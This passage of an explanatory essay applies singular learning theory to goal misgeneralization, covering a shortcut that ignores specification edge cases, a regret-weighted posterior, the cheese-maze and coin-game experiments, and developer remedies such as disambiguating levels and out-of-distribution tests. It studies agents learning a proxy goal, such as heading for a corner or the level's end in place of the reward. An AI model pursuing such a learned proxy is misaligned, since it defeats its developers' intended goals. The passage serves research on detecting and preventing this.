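Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make a stronger case, in which the exceptions do occur in training. They imagine a developer who supplies a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications that together determine a single way of behaving, so the intended behaviour is the unique global minimum of the average loss. Representing all the rules and edge cases may still require many effective parameters, while a shortcut that complies on most training inputs may need far fewer. The posterior can give more weight to a simpler solution until n/log n passes the threshold given earlier, so a learner with limited data may learn the shortcut.

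The edge cases are in the support of the training distribution, so this argument doesn't confuse the two kinds of complexity. Suppose an edge case appears once in 100,000 examples, handling it raises the learning coefficient by 10, and getting it wrong raises the loss on that example by 1. By the same threshold, the posterior favours ignoring the edge case until the data include about 166 correct examples of it.

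The case depends on several assumptions. The data must be correct and complete enough to make the intended behaviour the unique optimum. The shortcut must be a separate local minimum with a lower coefficient, and the dataset must be smaller than the threshold. The terms the approximation omits must roughly cancel. Gradient descent must resemble the posterior, with more training steps acting like more examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present the theory as a proof of concept for this mechanism and do not measure the coefficients of aligned and misaligned solutions.

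A preference for simplicity can also help. In Carroll and colleagues' regression experiment, which is cited as evidence about gradient descent, only the simpler solution worked on new tasks.

If the data specifies the intended behaviour, a Bayesian learner will eventually learn it given enough data. In the coin game, more data does not help if the coin is always at the end.

### Regret in place of prediction error

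The theory was built for prediction, and an agent in reinforcement learning has no correct outputs to predict. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, replace the excess loss with regret. Let R(w) be the expected return of the policy with parameter w, and let R_max be the highest possible expected return. The regret is

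G(w) = R_max − R(w).

It is zero for optimal policies and positive for all others. In place of the usual posterior, they give each parameter a probability density proportional to

exp(−nβG_n(w)) φ(w),

where φ is the prior, β is the inverse temperature, and G_n(w) is an estimate of regret from n trajectories. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in one attempt at a level. Other policies may have generated the trajectories, so the estimate weights each one by its probability under w divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. The environment's own probabilities cancel in this ratio, so the agent does not need to know them.

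Elliott and colleagues prove that the total weight near an optimal parameter w₀ scales as

e^(−nβG_n(w₀)) · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1),

where λ and m are the learning coefficient and multiplicity of the regret function near w₀. The result has the same form as Watanabe's, and so does the trade-off: a simple policy with higher regret can dominate at first and give way to a more complex policy with lower regret.

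The proof requires that no possible trajectory earn more than the best expected return from its starting state. This requirement holds if actions have deterministic results and the model contains an optimal policy. It can fail in a game of chance. If the best available bet pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, a lucky trajectory earns 1, while the best expected return is 0.5. For local minima that are not optimal, the theorem needs a further condition on how much the estimated regret varies.

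Weighting by regret is also a modelling choice, not a consequence of Bayes' rule. Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves λ unchanged but multiplies every difference in regret by ten, so the preference switches after fewer trajectories.

#### The cheese experiment

Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction in a simplified version of the corner maze from Abdel Sadek and colleagues. A mouse moves on an open 11-by-11 grid and receives a reward for reaching the cheese, with a larger return for shorter paths. The cheese is in a random cell with probability p and in the top left corner otherwise. The agent is a network with 15 convolutional layers.

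At intermediate values of p, training usually moved through several plateaus, with sharp drops in regret between them. Elliott and colleagues estimated the local learning coefficient in 25 training runs with p = 0.6.

| Policy | Mean estimated coefficient | Standard deviation between estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| Heads for the top left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
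| Goes directly to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The estimated coefficient rose as regret fell, a pattern that Elliott and colleagues call "opposing staircases". If training had stopped on the second plateau, the agent would have headed for the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They suggest that goal misgeneralization is arguably an example of training favoring a simpler policy over a better one.

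The rise fits the theory, but its timing is harder to reconcile with it. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.98, a count over all starting positions gives the second policy a regret of about 0.37 at p = 0.6. If the coefficients differ by about 203 and β = 1, the posterior should switch to the third policy after about 4,600 trajectories. In the run that Elliott and colleagues describe in detail, the agent was still on the second plateau after 2,000 gradient steps. At three trajectories per step, it would already have trained on 6,000. Elliott and colleagues leave open how training steps correspond to the sample size n, and the arbitrary scale of rewards prevents a firm prediction.

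The theorem also assumes that policies depend analytically on the weights, but this network uses ReLU units. The estimated coefficients fell gradually during the later part of the third plateau, although the policy barely changed. This is possible because each coefficient is defined at a parameter, and training can move between parameters that give almost the same policy.

#### Changing where the cheese appears

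The coefficient of the regret function depends on the distribution of levels, just as the usual coefficient depends on the input distribution. Total regret is an average over starting states of a regret that is never negative. Changing p from 0.4 to 0.7 multiplies the probability of each starting state by a bounded factor, so the exact coefficient at an optimal policy stays the same, by the earlier comparison of volumes. At p = 0 the cheese is always in the corner, so the support shrinks and the coefficient can fall.

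Elliott and colleagues also took networks that had trained with positive p and estimated their coefficients at p = 0. The corner policy and the cheese policy both have zero regret there, so regret cannot be used to distinguish them. The estimates often showed a spike or a sudden change in slope when a network moved from one policy to the other. But the estimates varied much more within and between runs than those at p = 0.6, and Elliott and colleagues do not use them to rank the two policies.

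An explanation of the original coin experiment would need such a ranking. The estimates of 126 and 329 come from a distribution that often puts the cheese away from the corner, so the higher figure includes the precision needed to reach cheese in other places. An agent trained with cheese only in the corner does not need that precision. The gap between the estimates therefore does not establish that the corner goal is simpler on the levels such an agent sees. Inferring this from the gap would repeat the mistake in the argument from complex values, where complexity on a wide range of situations is used in place of complexity in training.

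### The one-dimensional coin problem

Levine cautions that the theory need not select the intended solution, and proposes a small version of the coin game as an open problem. A two-layer network learns by gradient descent to imitate optimal play on a line. The coin is at the right end except in a fraction ε of episodes, where its position is random. The problem is to find the probability, over random initial weights, that the trained network moves right when the coin is to the left. The answer should depend on ε, the number of hidden units and the way the network receives its input.

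Levine notes that for linear policies, the learned goal is known to depend on how the input is encoded, not on the initial weights. A two-weight example shows why. The input is (s, t) when the coin and the end of the level are both to the right, and (−s, t) when the coin is to the left, where s and t are positive scales chosen by the designer. The agent moves right if w₁ times the first number plus w₂ times the second is positive.

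With ε = 0, every training input is (s, t) and the correct action is always "right". The logistic loss is

log(1 + e^(−(s·w₁ + t·w₂))),

and each step of gradient descent adds a positive multiple of (s, t) to the weights. The weights grow without limit in this direction, so their starting values eventually stop mattering. On the new input (−s, t), the output then has the sign of t² − s². If t is larger than s, the agent moves right and misses the coin. If s is larger, it moves left and reaches the coin.

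The training loss depends on the weights only through s·w₁ + t·w₂, so its shape favors neither following the coin nor following the end. The encoding determines which is favored, much as the prior did in the linear regression model. Doubling s doubles the effect of each unit of w₁, which resembles widening the prior for that weight.

If training also includes (−s, t) with the correct action "left", gradient descent eventually produces a model that handles both inputs correctly for any positive s and t. Levine says that, under certain convergence assumptions, standard approximations for networks with infinitely many hidden units agree with the linear result. For finite networks, the problem is open even with two hidden units and ε = 0.

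### What developers can do

The most direct remedy is to add disambiguating inputs to training, as Langosco and colleagues did with 2 per cent of levels. These inputs give the unintended goal a higher loss, so their effect on a Bayesian learner grows in proportion to the amount of data. But someone has to find or generate them, and an adversary can help only if it can reach them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward on these levels is correct. That may be hard to ensure in rare cases the designer did not foresee, and a wrong reward would train the agent towards the wrong goal.

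An agent might also learn from new inputs that come without rewards. *CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning on the test levels without reward information. It turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. This approach still requires access to the new situations before the agent's behaviour in them matters.

Another option is to change the frequency of inputs on which the candidate goals agree. The bracket experiments showed that this can change which rule networks learn. Elliott and colleagues propose applying the same method to an agent's starting states. The method requires examples of both solutions and some way to tell them apart, so it cannot target a proxy that nobody has identified. It also does not always have an effect. In the linear model with x₁ = x₂ throughout training, changing how often each input occurs does not change the posterior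 along the line of true parameters.

Developers can also test a trained system on inputs outside the training range. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this by moving the cheese to each open position in a maze and recording where the agent still reached it. Such a test can reveal a wrong goal that doesn't show up in the training loss. If a system passes 300 independent tests without a failure, developers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 1 per cent, but only for situations drawn from the same distribution as the tests.

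A failed test may also leave several explanations of what the system has learned. The agents that ran past the coin could have been moving right or heading for the wall at the end of the level. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable. The agent passed through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, so its policy was to keep moving right. A separate part of the network estimates future reward, and its estimates were highest just before the wall. The two parts had learned different proxies, but the difference did not show in ordinary levels, where the agent cannot go past the wall.
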